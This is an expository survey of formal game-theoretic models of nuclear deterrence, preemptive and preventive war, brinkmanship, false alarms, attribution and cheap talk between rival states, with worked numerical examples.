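This argument is about numbers of similar weapons, and Schelling thought it too specialised to make a strong case for arms races. A treaty that cut the attacker's accurate missiles and spared the victim's submarines would have the opposite effect. The calculation also assumes that shots succeed or fail independently and that the victim is in its usual state of readiness. Wohlstetter warned against assuming a "Western-preferred" Soviet strategy, meaning one convenient for the defender. A real attacker can wait until the victim is less ready. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds once immobilised a very large part of the B-36 bomber fleet when it was America's main retaliatory force.

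Schelling's approach leads to an odd preference for inaccurate missiles that can hit only cities, carried by submarines nobody can find, over accurate missiles standing in the open. The submarine missiles give their owner no reason to fire first, whereas the accurate ones do, because they can destroy enemy missiles and won't survive if their owner waits. Schelling thought the American navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, if only to learn how to hide its own, but should hope that none existed, since Soviet leaders who felt safe would have less reason to strike first. He compared a stable balance to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with each side holding the other's population.

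### Would the victim really retaliate?

Surviving weapons deter an attack only if the attacker expects the victim to use them. Retaliation can't bring back the cities already lost, and it may provoke the attacker into destroying those that remain. A government that cared only about future consequences might therefore not retaliate, and an attacker that foresaw this would be harder to deter.

Doubts about the victim's resolve are nearly harmless in peacetime but dangerous in a crisis, at least when the threatened loss is as large as in these examples. In the calm example, a 0.2 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attacker. An attacker that is 90 per cent sure of destroying the victim's forces is therefore still deterred if it sees a 2 per cent chance that the victim would fire whatever was left. In the crisis example, the chance of retaliation has to be above 10 per cent,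 so the same attacker would not quite be deterred even if the victim was certain to fire its surviving weapons.

One way to make a threat of retaliation credible is to take the decision out of the government's hands. American troops in Western Europe served as a "trip wire", because the Soviet Union could not attack without killing Americans and drawing the United States into the war. Schelling imagined a more extreme device, a black box that spins a roulette wheel every day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner can't stop it until the rival gives way, so the rival has no reason to test the owner's nerve.

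A threat can work without making war certain. If defiance gains a rival 1 and war costs it X, the threat works when it carries a probability of war above 1/(1 + X). If war costs 99, that threshold is 1 per cent. Any further risk is unnecessary and also endangers the threatener, because war may start by chance before the rival has had time to comply. Schelling saw chance as a way to scale down a threat that would otherwise be too large to be believed.

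### Brinkmanship

A threat of mutual destruction can become believable when the outcome is partly left to chance. If two people are in a boat and one threatens to drown them both, the other won't believe it. If the first starts rocking the boat, the threat becomes believable, because the boat may tip over even though neither wants it to. Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where a country may fall despite its best efforts, rather than a cliff edge where a leader can calmly decide whether to jump.

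A government that announces that it "may" retaliate, but can still choose, gives its enemy reason to assume that it will choose not to. The uncertainty about retaliation has to come from something the government does not fully control, such as a false alarm, an officer acting on delegated authority, or who happens to be in the room when ministers make a hurried decision. A small force that could never win a local war can deter an invasion in this way, because any fighting makes a general war more likely.

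Making a rival stop something is harder than keeping it from starting. A country can deter a rival by putting troops in its way and leaving the next move to it, but to make the rival withdraw, the country has to create a risk of war and sustain it until the rival gives in. A 1 per cent weekly risk of war adds up to about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year. A country that succeeds once may only have been lucky, so its success does not show that the method is safe.

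*Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 1987) models a crisis under mutually assured destruction in which neither side has full information about the other. In the model, the less resolute side sometimes prevails, and some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute opponent. A reputation for toughness therefore does not reliably make others back down.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, examined how the length of a conventional war affects the risk of nuclear war. Evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer, which leaves more time for an accident. In his model, a conventional war ends at the rate α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the defender's chance of winning and α is a constant, while accidents start a nuclear exchange at a fixed rate *n*. If *n* is one fifth of α, an even contest ends in a nuclear exchange about 5 per cent of the time,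 compared with about 2 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

Fear of nuclear war can therefore lead a state to use overwhelming force to end a conflict quickly, which Schram offers as an explanation for the Soviet Union's harsh suppression of the Hungarian revolution in 1956. The same fear can also increase the number of troops needed for deterrence. Because the nuclear risk frightens the defender as well as the challenger, the defender may need a stronger army to make its threat to fight credible.

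### When a costlier war invites challenges

Other states can extract concessions from a state that is desperate to avoid war. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* models this with a bargaining game in which each side holds half of a territory and can send troops to claim more. If only one side sends troops, the other can concede the claim or fight, and if both do, war follows. The more harmful a war would be, the more land the challenged side will give up to avoid it, so a challenger has more to gain.

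The following example uses invented numbers. Moving first raises a side's chance of winning a war from 50 to 80 per cent. Each side values a share of land at the square root of that share, so losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. Making a challenge also reduces a side's gain by an amount that only that side knows, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The two columns of gains show the values before this amount is subtracted.

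| Cost of war to each side | Share the challenged side insists on keeping | Gain from challenging a peaceful rival | Gain from challenging a rival that also challenges | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.28 | 0.30 | 8.2% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 8.5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 8.7% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.29 | 0.10 | 6.0% |

In the first three rows, a challenge is slightly more attractive when the rival challenges too, as in a stag hunt. As the cost of war rises, the challenger can demand more and war becomes more likely. At a cost of 0.2, the challenged side would rather give up everything than fight. The challenger can then demand nothing more, so further increases in cost only make both sides more cautious. By the fourth row the game has become chicken, because a challenge is now less attractive when the rival challenges too. The increase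 in the chance of war is small in this example. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the increase occurs for equally matched sides, but its size depends on the numbers chosen.

They connect the result with the *stability-instability paradox*, the idea that a stable nuclear balance encourages smaller conflicts. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart stated it in 1956, and it later became associated with the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Because of it, American strategists worried during the Cold War that the Soviet Union might feel safe enough to invade Western Europe with conventional forces. Some responded by looking for ways to make nuclear war more likely if such an invasion came, which they called "coupling".

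Kroenig and Trager (2015) derived the paradox in another way in a draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*. In their model, states first decide whether to start a conventional war and then whether to launch nuclear weapons. If either side could gain a great deal from a nuclear first strike, both know that a conventional war would turn nuclear, so neither starts one. Secure retaliatory forces remove that danger and make conventional war a real option again. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, by contrast, the challenger counts on its rival to give in, and war breaks out when each side counts on the other to do so.

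Kroenig and Trager also tested the idea on pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. A stable nuclear balance was associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a military dispute. This estimate rests on only 46 disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Their basic measure counted a pair as stable if each state could deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland, a much weaker requirement than having a force that would survive an attack.

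The paradox also does not follow from every reasonable model. Kroenig and Trager note that if conventional wars become nuclear by accident rather than by choice, more nuclear danger can produce more conventional conflict. The stronger army may hold back for fear of escalation, which gives the weaker side a better chance. The paradox is best treated as a possible side effect of secure retaliation, and the strength of that effect depends on how a small war would become a large one.

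### Launching on warning

A state that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them on warning, before the enemy's missiles arrive. This leaves the attacker little hope of disarming it, but it also means that a false warning could start a war.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, only about 1 per cent of alarms signal a real attack. If the daily chance rises to one in 100 during a crisis, about 91 per cent do. A government therefore has much more reason to believe an alarm during a crisis, even though the equipment is no more accurate.

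Whether the government should then fire depends partly on its enemy's forces. If it could disarm the enemy with 90 per cent confidence, its critical risk is about 10 per cent. The probability of attack after a crisis alarm is far higher than that, so it does better to fire. If its chance of disarming the enemy is only 5 per cent, the critical risk is about 95 per cent, and it does better to wait even though an attack is probably under way. Ellsberg pointed out that any warning system sometimes produces ambiguous signs of attack. A country with vulnerable missiles must therefore worry about false alarms in its enemy's system as well as its own.

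*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) uses methods developed for judging medical tests to analyse the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms in an alliance that votes on whether to retaliate. Suppose each of four members independently recognises 80 per cent of real attacks and mistakes 10 per cent of false alarms for attacks. If two votes are enough, the alliance retaliates after 97 per cent of real attacks and 5 per cent of false alarms. If all four must agree, the figures are 41 per cent and 0.01 per cent. In the paper's own calculations, a rule of two votes out of four produced retaliation about 92 per cent of the time on average, excluding one case in which the members were close to guessing. That makes the threat credible, but a 5 per cent chance of answering a false alarm with nuclear weapons would be very hard to accept.

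A government that receives warning of an attack can also ready its forces instead of firing. It can send its bombers into the air, where missiles aimed at their bases can't destroy them, and let the enemy see that a surprise attack would fail. But Schelling noticed that the aircraft have to land eventually and the crews get tired, so an enemy that waits will find them more vulnerable than before. As that moment approaches, the government may feel that it has to attack first. He suggested designing alerts that forces could sustain for longer, even if this lowered their peak readiness, and using the extra days for emergency negotiations.

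### Why defences can make attack more likely

Schelling distinguished between defending weapons and defending cities. A system with an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb offers little comfort, but one that saves half the country's missiles may guarantee devastating retaliation, which strengthens deterrence.

City defences can weaken deterrence because they work best against an enemy that has already been hit. Suppose a defence stops each incoming missile with probability 0.9. It is nearly useless against a full attack by 200 missiles, because about 20 get through. But if its owner strikes first and leaves the enemy with 4 missiles, the defence has a 66 per cent chance of stopping them all. If 40 missiles survive, that chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. The same defence can therefore alarm the owner of a small arsenal while posing little threat to the deterrent value of a large,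 well-protected one.

In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel 2008), a defence reduces its owner's incentive to preempt because the owner has less to fear from a surprise attack. This benefit applies only in the opening period of a war, while protection from retaliation, which raises the owner's predatory incentive, lasts as long as the war does. Suppose a defence saves its owner 4 in the period when it suffers a surprise attack and 1 in any other period of war. Its preemptive incentive falls by 3. Its predatory incentive rises by 9 if it values each period at 0.9 of the one before, but by only 1 if it values each period at half of the one before. Defences are therefore more likely to endanger peace when states care about the distant future, unless the defences help the victim of a surprise attack far more than anyone else.

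Missile defence also changes how states bargain. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, a state that would suffer less in a war has less reason to give up land, so its rival gains less from a challenge. A state may therefore want missile defence even if it never wants to attack. But if both sides acquired defences that halved the harm from war, from 0.4 to 0.2 in the example above, the chance of war would rise from 6.0 to 8.7 per cent.

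Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that some alliances avoid the problem. If an ally promises to help a country only when it suffers an unprovoked attack, that country has less to fear from waiting and gets no protection if it attacks first. The promise works only if the ally can tell who attacked first. If it can't, the alliance has the same drawbacks as a shield.

### When the victim doesn't know who attacked

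Retaliation has the same weakness if the victim can't tell who attacked it. A missile's path usually shows where it came from, but a computer attack may leave no reliable trace. If punishment means a loss of 1,000, a 0.2 per cent risk of it is enough to deter an attacker, so even a poor chance of being identified is sufficient. If the loss is only 5, as it might be in retaliation for a minor computer attack, the risk has to be about 12 per cent.

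Uncertainty about who attacked lowers the punishment an attacker expects, and it also affects the defender's decision to retaliate. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender facing several possible attackers. The defender may miss an attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. It wants to punish the guilty but is worse off if it punishes the innocent, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough of who attacked.

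Suppose an attack leaves no clue about its source and two states are equally likely to be responsible. If one of them starts attacking three times as often as the other, the probability that it is responsible rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and the other's falls to 25 per cent. The less suspect state now runs less risk of punishment, so it attacks more often too. One aggressive state therefore lowers the risk for all the others. Baliga and colleagues cite American claims that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics, when North Korea was already a natural suspect.

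Yet the process doesn't escalate without limit, and the model has only one equilibrium. How suspect a state is depends on how often it attacks compared with the others. If all of them attack twice as often, none becomes less suspect, so they can't all use one another's attacks to avoid blame.

Baliga and colleagues find that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if this doesn't make the attackers harder to tell apart. But seeking too much certainty about who attacked can weaken deterrence. Suppose a defender retaliates when it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked, and the evidence usually points to one suspect with 80 per cent confidence. A guilty suspect then always faces retaliation. Now suppose a new test proves guilt in half of the cases in which the suspect is guilty. When the test finds nothing, the defender's confidence drops to 67 per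 cent and it does not retaliate. The guilty suspect now escapes retaliation half the time, although the defender is better informed.

A defender can avoid this trap if it can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. According to Baliga and colleagues, the best policy does not increase retaliation after every attack, and may call for less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It also directs additional threats at the states that are easiest to deter, because their attacks are easy to trace or they have much to lose. These are not necessarily the most aggressive states.

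## Formal models of agreements between sides that could strike first

Rivals can also avoid war by agreeing on how to share what they are disputing. Courts and police enforce such agreements within a country, but no authority can reliably do so between states, so a deal lasts only if each side would rather keep it than attack. A first-strike advantage makes deals harder to sustain, because a side that breaks one by attacking gains that advantage.

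### The gunslingers' bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Unlike Schelling's householder, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, and A's share is *x*. Let *p_f* be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and *p_s* its chance if B does. War costs the two sides *c_A* and *c_B*. Attacking first is worth *p_f* − *c_A* to A, so A keeps the deal only if *x* is at least that much. Attacking first is worth 1 − *p_s* − *c_B* to B, so B keeps the deal only if *x* is at most *p_s* + *c_B*. No share satisfies both sides if

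*p_f* − *p_s* > *c_A* + *c_B*.

So no deal is self-enforcing if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. The next table applies this to a case in which *p_f* is 0.7 and *p_s* is 0.3.

| Cost of war to each side | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Deals that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
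| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Only an equal split |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Shares from 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 1 | Every division |

In the first row, each side would get 0.5 from an equal split but only 0.35 from a war in which both attacked at once. However, either side could get 0.55 by breaking the agreement without warning.

Mutually assured destruction raises the losses from war far beyond those in the last row, so every division becomes enforceable, even one that leaves a side with nothing. It doesn't determine which division the sides should agree on, so two states with secure arsenals still have much to dispute. The result assumes that both sides can retaliate after an attack, since an attacker that could disarm its victim would suffer few of these losses.

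Fearon distinguishes this kind of offensive advantage from two others. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending but doesn't change who wins, some enforceable deal always remains, although the range of such deals is narrower. Offensive weapons may also make total victory and total defeat both more likely, which can favour peace. Suppose a state values a share of territory at the square root of that share, and a war would leave it with either 40 or 60 per cent, each equally likely. Ignoring losses from the fighting, that war is worth about 0.70 to the state, while a war that would leave it with everything or nothing is worth only 0.50. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, likewise argues that a larger offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions.

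### Why repetition is not enough

In many repeated games, players cooperate because each can punish a betrayal later. The best-known such strategy, tit-for-tat, is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. Suppose each side gets 3 in a peaceful period, 5 if it betrays a peaceful partner, and 0 if both attack. If each values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, lasting peace is worth 30, while betrayal is worth only 5 if the victim retaliates from then on.

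Fearon points out that the threat of retaliation doesn't work for gunslingers, because the victim is dead and can't retaliate. If the first betrayal eliminates the victim and the winner collects 5 in every later period, betrayal is worth 50. Caring more about the future doesn't help, because it raises the value of peace and the value of betrayal in the same proportion.

Baliga and Sjöström note that patience can make an attack more attractive, because the losses from war come once while the gain from eliminating a rival lasts. Suppose a resource is worth 1 in each period and peace gives a side half of it. Attacking brings a one-time loss of 1 and a 70 per cent chance of owning the whole resource from that period on. If the side values the next period at half of the present one, peace is worth 1 and attacking 0.4. If it values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, peace is worth 5 and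 attacking 6. Patience favoured peace in the earlier payoff tables because they held the value of a first strike fixed.

Reciprocity becomes possible again once the victim is likely enough to survive. In the tit-for-tat example, betrayal is worth 5 at once, plus 45 later if the victim is destroyed. Peace is therefore better if the victim has more than about a 44 per cent chance of surviving to retaliate. If retaliation would destroy the attacker, rather than only reduce its later payoffs to 0, a much lower chance of survival is enough.

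A secure second strike can therefore support arms treaties as well as deterrence. Since neither side can eliminate the other, each will survive to answer a smaller breach of an agreement, such as a hidden missile or a refused inspection, with a limited breach of its own. This tit-for-tat can sustain treaties that would be worthless if either side could eliminate the other by striking first.

### First strikes and shifting power

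Fearon treated preemptive and preventive war as separate commitment problems. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows that the same mechanism can produce both. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each side can secure by fighting now, M₁′ what the first side will be able to secure in the next period, B the total value of the benefits they are dividing, and δ the weight they give to the next period. Bargaining breaks down if

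δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left-hand side of the inequality is the increase in what the first side can take by force. The right-hand side is the surplus from peace, which is the amount left over after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting. If the increase is larger than the surplus, the side losing power does better to fight at once.

Suppose again that whoever strikes first wins 70 per cent of the time, and that war destroys 20 per cent of the prize. If state 2 attacks now, state 1 can expect 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24 of the prize. If state 2 negotiates instead, state 1 gets the chance to strike first, which is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. Negotiating therefore shifts 0.32 of the prize towards state 1 but saves only the 0.20 that war would destroy, so state 2 attacks if both sides are patient.

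War can also break out without a first-strike advantage if one state is growing. Suppose state 1 would win a war 30 per cent of the time this year and 70 per cent of the time from next year on. The shift is again 0.32 and peace again saves only 0.20, so state 2 launches a preventive war. In both examples, peace is possible only if war would destroy more than about 29 per cent of the prize. Mutually assured destruction easily meets this condition, so it removes the motives for both preventive war and preemption. But it can't do so until both sides have secure forces, and a state may attack to stop its rival from acquiring them.

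To see why state 1 can't prevent war by making concessions, suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year and both sides value next year at 0.9 of this year. Fighting now is worth 5.6 to state 2. State 1 can offer at most everything this year and then the 0.44 a year that it will have no reason to take back once it is strong, which is worth only 4.96 in total. Giving state 2 a permanent 60 per cent share would be better than war for both sides, with a total of 6 for state 2 and 4 for state 1. But state 1 would not keep to that agreement, because from next year it could get 0.56 a year by fighting instead of 0.4.

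In such a war, the two sides agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives. The declining state may not expect an attack, but Fearon writes that it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Since Iraq was never likely to invade the United States, he thinks the war aimed to stop Iraq from gaining bargaining power over oil.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. If two patient states spend 25 per cent of their combined resources every year on deterring each other, and war would permanently destroy 20 per cent, at least one of them would do better to fight and, if it won, disarm. President Eisenhower raised this concern in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of indefinite deterrence might drive the United States to war or to some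 form of dictatorship.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that Powell's explanation of how wars start doesn't explain how they end. If a commitment problem causes a war, fighting should solve it, yet by their count 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended without total victory. In their own model, a war is a series of battles, and surprise gives an advantage in only one of them. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance in each battle that one side collapses. If the sides' combined resources are enough for twelve battles, peace is impossible, because an attacker stands to win so much that even a threat to fight to exhaustion can't deter it. If they are enough for only eleven, that threat could keep the peace between equally resolute sides.

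Fighting can therefore make peace possible by using up what a surprise attack would win. But the threat to fight to exhaustion is hard to believe, because both sides would gain from settling early after a surprise attack, and the attacker knows this in advance. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that a large shift in power causes war only if the victim also can't make a believable threat to fight on for long enough. This qualifies the case for reciprocity, since a victim that survives but would rather settle than punish may not deter an attack.

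### When honest moves look like attacks

Under reciprocity, a side may also punish a betrayal that never happened. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models two groups that take turns acting, with a new leader each time. Each leader sees only the other group's last move, which sometimes looks like an attack when it was peaceful but never looks peaceful when it was an attack. The other group also has a small chance of being one that always attacks. Otherwise, the groups are in a stag hunt.

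In the stag hunt from the first table (payoffs 10, 5, 0 and −5), a single misreading can start a run of real attacks between two groups that both want peace. Suppose leaders misread 1 per cent of peaceful moves as attacks and initially see a 10 per cent chance that the other group is hostile. If the other group's first move looks like an attack, the leader raises that estimate to 92 per cent and retaliates. The other group can't tell that this is retaliation, so it retaliates too.

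The run of attacks can't last forever, because the leaders know that mistakes happen. An accident becomes more likely as the number of moves grows, so a later attack is weaker evidence that the other group is hostile. In this example, a leader who sees an attack after six moves is 65.5 per cent sure that the other group is hostile. That is just below the 66.3 per cent at which a peaceful move stops being worth the risk, so the leader tries one. If the other group is not hostile, cooperation usually resumes until the next mistake.

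Better information helps only a little. If leaders misread only one peaceful move in a thousand, accidents are ten times rarer, but an apparent attack is more convincing, so leaders now wait 58 moves before they try peace regardless of what they have seen. Between two peaceful groups, the share of moves that look like attacks falls only from 3.4 to 2.9 per cent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that this waste doesn't vanish as misreadings become ever rarer, unless the initial suspicion vanishes too.

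The spiral depends on short memories. A group that knew the fighting began because the other side misread its move would realise that the retaliation revealed nothing about the other side, and would return to peace. Recovery also requires the game to be a stag hunt, since in a prisoner's dilemma both groups would always attack, and both groups must survive the fighting to try peace again. The model therefore fits border clashes and ethnic violence better than a surprise nuclear attack. Two states with secure arsenals might recover in this way from a misread military exercise, but probably not from a misread missile launch.

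### How much war first-strike advantage explains

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. If they were large enough to rule out every deal, the rivals could not have been at peace earlier, when they had the same weapons. Even in July 1914, he argues, leaders didn't reason that one side would want to attack no matter what they agreed. He thinks these advantages more often make other causes of war worse by leaving less room for a deal.

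In the third row of the table above, for example, only shares between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. If the only practical border is a river that gives one side 0.4 of the disputed territory and the other 0.6, no deal will hold. Without the first-strike advantage, each side would win half the time and any share from 0.25 to 0.75 would hold, so the river could serve as the border whichever side got the larger part. A narrow range also leaves little margin for error when the two sides are bluffing about their strength.

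Fearon's argument from earlier peace is persuasive when military technology changes slowly. It is weaker when a new weapon suddenly creates a first-strike advantage, or when a crisis reduces what each side expects to get from peace, because earlier peace is then weak evidence about the present. Fearon considers preventive motives more common and more important than preemptive ones, but suspects that they too usually combine with other causes.

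### Outside enforcement

An outside power can make a deal hold by punishing whoever breaks it. In the first row of the table, where each side's cost of war is 0.15, a penalty of 0.05 on the attacker would be just enough to make an equal split hold. Baliga and Sjöström consider a mediator who offers an equal split in a treaty that binds each side only if both sign. In their model of the Hobbesian trap, it is an equilibrium for every possible player to sign, although all of them would have attacked without the treaty. Even with enforcement, a side that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing how much the other dislikes war may offer too little and end up fighting.

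A penalty for breaking a treaty can protect one state but leave another more exposed to attack. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) models an aggressor with two possible victims. If the aggressor signs a non-aggression treaty with the second, it faces a greater penalty for attacking that victim later, so the second victim has less reason to help the first. A treaty that penalizes the second victim for staying out of the fight can have the opposite effect, because joining may then be its better choice.

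### Agreements in small steps

Dividing a large concession into small ones can prevent a war over a gradual shift in power. In an example adapted from Baliga and Sjöström, B holds 10 per cent of a territory, and its chance of winning a war is 50 per cent plus 0.4 times the percentage it holds, so 54 per cent at the start. Whoever wins, each side suffers losses worth a tenth of the territory's value. B would rather fight than accept its present share. Because any land B gains makes it stronger, A would have to raise B's share to 67 per cent to remove its reason to attack, but A would rather fight than let B have more than 64 per cent.

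The two sides can avoid war if A can hand over the land in instalments. When both sides value the next period at 0.9 times the present one, B's share rises to 17 per cent, then 24, then 29, and gradually approaches 67. Each instalment is just enough to stop B from fighting, and A keeps what the two sides save by avoiding war. This works only if B cannot take an instalment and immediately use it to attack. Either a short binding truce or a delay before new land adds to military strength would prevent that.

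Small steps fail if one of them makes a large difference to military power. In Powell's version, war destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits. If that fraction is 20 per cent, a mountain pass makes war certain only if it raises a side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Fearon suggests that Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A rising state can also transfer some of its new strength to its rival, as great powers did when they allowed one another compensating gains in territory.

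Instalments don't solve the gunslingers' problem, because the advantage of surprise passes to the other side all at once. Disarming in instalments also has limits. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only until one of them would rather attack. His draft *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) finds that two equal states may build up weapons until neither would gain enough of an advantage from suddenly adding more. An agreement to go below that level would not hold without some other safeguard.

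### Giving up the ability to surprise

A state can also make a deal possible by limiting its own ability to attack. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's models, only a player who has mobilised can attack, and each player sees whether the other has mobilised. In the earlier example of the Hobbesian trap, this reduces the chance of war from certainty to about 10 per cent, and only about 8 per cent of players mobilise. The remaining risk comes almost entirely from the 5 per cent who would attack regardless, since a player who has not mobilised cannot strike them first.

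*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a mechanism that would lock or degrade a state's own key assets if it struck first. In Fearon's model, this raises the attacker's cost of war. If war costs each side 0.15, no deal holds. But if A alone installs a device that would cost it another 0.15 for attacking first, shares for A between 0.40 and 0.45 become enforceable. These are more than the 0.35 A would expect from a war in which both attacked at once, but less than half, so the side that restrains itself has to accept the smaller share. If both sides installed the device, an equal split would hold.

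The device would have to distinguish a first strike from retaliation, and states would have an incentive to trick it. A simpler restriction, such as disabling a weapon outside a permitted area, would require detecting only the weapon's location. It would be easier to agree on and harder to trick, but it would prevent only surprise attacks that require the weapon to leave the area.

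## Formal models of hiding, showing and lying about preparations

Whether an agreement holds depends partly on what each side can see. Giving up the means of surprise attack won't reassure a rival that can't verify it, but inspections close enough to verify it may also show the rival where to aim. Game theorists have modelled several versions of this problem and reached different answers about whether more visibility prevents war, mostly because their models differ in what becomes visible.

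### What a rival might see

A rival may learn about a state's intentions, the size of its forces, their location, or preparations under way, such as fuelling missiles or moving troops to a border. It can learn one of these without learning the others. For example, a satellite photograph can show how many bombers are at an airfield but not whether the state wants a war.

If the side that strikes first wins, visible preparations give the rival a reason to preempt, so an attacker hides them. A frightened state that is only preparing to defend itself may hide its preparations too, because from outside they look much like an attacker's. Under mutually assured destruction, each side wants its rival to know that it has retaliatory forces, such as a submarine fleet, because secret forces don't deter. It still hides where they are, because forces that the enemy can track may not survive to retaliate.

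| | First striker wins | Mutually assured destruction |
|---|---|---|
| What to hide | Preparations, and the location of vulnerable weapons | The location of retaliatory forces |
| What to show | Peaceful intentions, or enough strength to discourage an attack | That enough forces would survive to retaliate |
| Which lie pays | An attacker claims to be peaceful, a weak side exaggerates its strength, and a strong side may feign weakness | A side with doubtful forces or resolve claims that it would certainly retaliate |
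| Does honest talk work? | Sometimes, if the gain from surprise is small and few would attack a peaceful rival | Yes, about not wanting a nuclear war, but much less about resolve in smaller disputes |

Under mutually assured destruction, a promise not to attack is believable because even a successful surprise attack would bring ruin on the attacker. The rival could work this out for itself, so the promise adds little information.

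*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive for players of any kind. A player has an incentive to deceive another about a fact if it gains by influencing the other's decision, would lose that influence if the other could observe the fact, and leads the other to act differently from how it would act if it knew the fact. The definition covers lies, omissions and refusing access to inspectors. It also implies that nobody can deceive a player about something it observes directly, which is the basic argument for transparency.

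### When cheap talk works

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that cheap talk, meaning messages that anyone can send without penalty and that bind nobody, can work between rivals who fear attack, even though an attacker also has a reason to sound peaceful. The game theorist Robert Aumann had argued in 1990 that this incentive makes communication especially difficult in a stag hunt.

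Their model applies the Hobbesian trap to arms races. Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons, and each knows its own cost of building but not its rival's. Either government would build if it were sure its rival was building.

Suppose the costs of building are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A government gains 1, before costs, if it builds and its rival does not, and loses 200 if its rival builds and it does not. Only the 1 per cent of governments whose costs are below 1 would build if they were certain that their rival would not. Without communication, that 1 per cent is enough to start the cascade described earlier, and every government builds.

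In another version of the model, each government first calls itself either a hawk or a dove. If tough governments said "hawk" and gentle ones said "dove", a "hawk" message would provoke the rival to arm, so the tough governments would lie. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the toughest governments do lie, yet the messages still carry information. With the numbers above, the toughest 7 per cent and the peaceful majority say "dove", while the 11 per cent between them say "hawk".

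If both say "hawk", neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the peaceful governments hold back and the toughest build. The fairly tough governments are willing to say "hawk" because they care most about matching their rival's choice, and after a hawkish message they can always predict it. Once they have done so, a government that hears "dove" faces only about an 8 per cent chance that the speaker is lying, and a peaceful government is willing to take that risk.

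In this example, the chance that neither side builds rises from zero to 68 per cent when the two sides can talk. If only one government in a thousand would build against a peaceful rival, the chance is 88 per cent. Baliga and Sjöström prove that it approaches 100 per cent as such governments become rarer.

Seeing intentions directly would work better than talk. Even if only one side's cost became known to both, the cascade would not start, and the example would have an equilibrium in which neither side builds about 96 per cent of the time. More visibility helps here because the danger comes entirely from doubt about motives.

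The paper classes Hitler as an insincere dove. In 1935 he accepted a treaty that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, and he later abandoned it. Ronald Reagan fits the role of the hawk, because he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases illustrate the strategies but don't test the model, since a historian can fit almost any negotiation to one of the three types after the event.

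The result also has two limits that matter for surprise attack. If the first-strike advantage is so large that most players would attack a peaceful neighbour, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and talk accomplishes nothing. Baliga and Sjöström also write that cheap talk can't be the solution if the danger comes from faulty warning systems rather than doubts about motives.

In many crisis models, a threatened state can only give in or refuse. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, lets it respond in other ways, such as building arms, finding allies or striking first, and finds that even statements that carry no direct penalty can then change what states believe about each other's intentions. This is plausible partly because a hostile remark can provoke those responses, which may harm the state that made it, so a state that doesn't mean a threat has some reason not to make it.

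### Reassurance that costs something

A peaceful state can also try to prove its intentions by accepting a loss that an aggressive state would find too great. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this in 1997 with two kinds of state, security-seekers and "greedy" states that want war. Each state knows which kind it is, but its rival doesn't. The game lasts several periods, so a state's early decisions about arms can reveal its kind before later, more dangerous ones.

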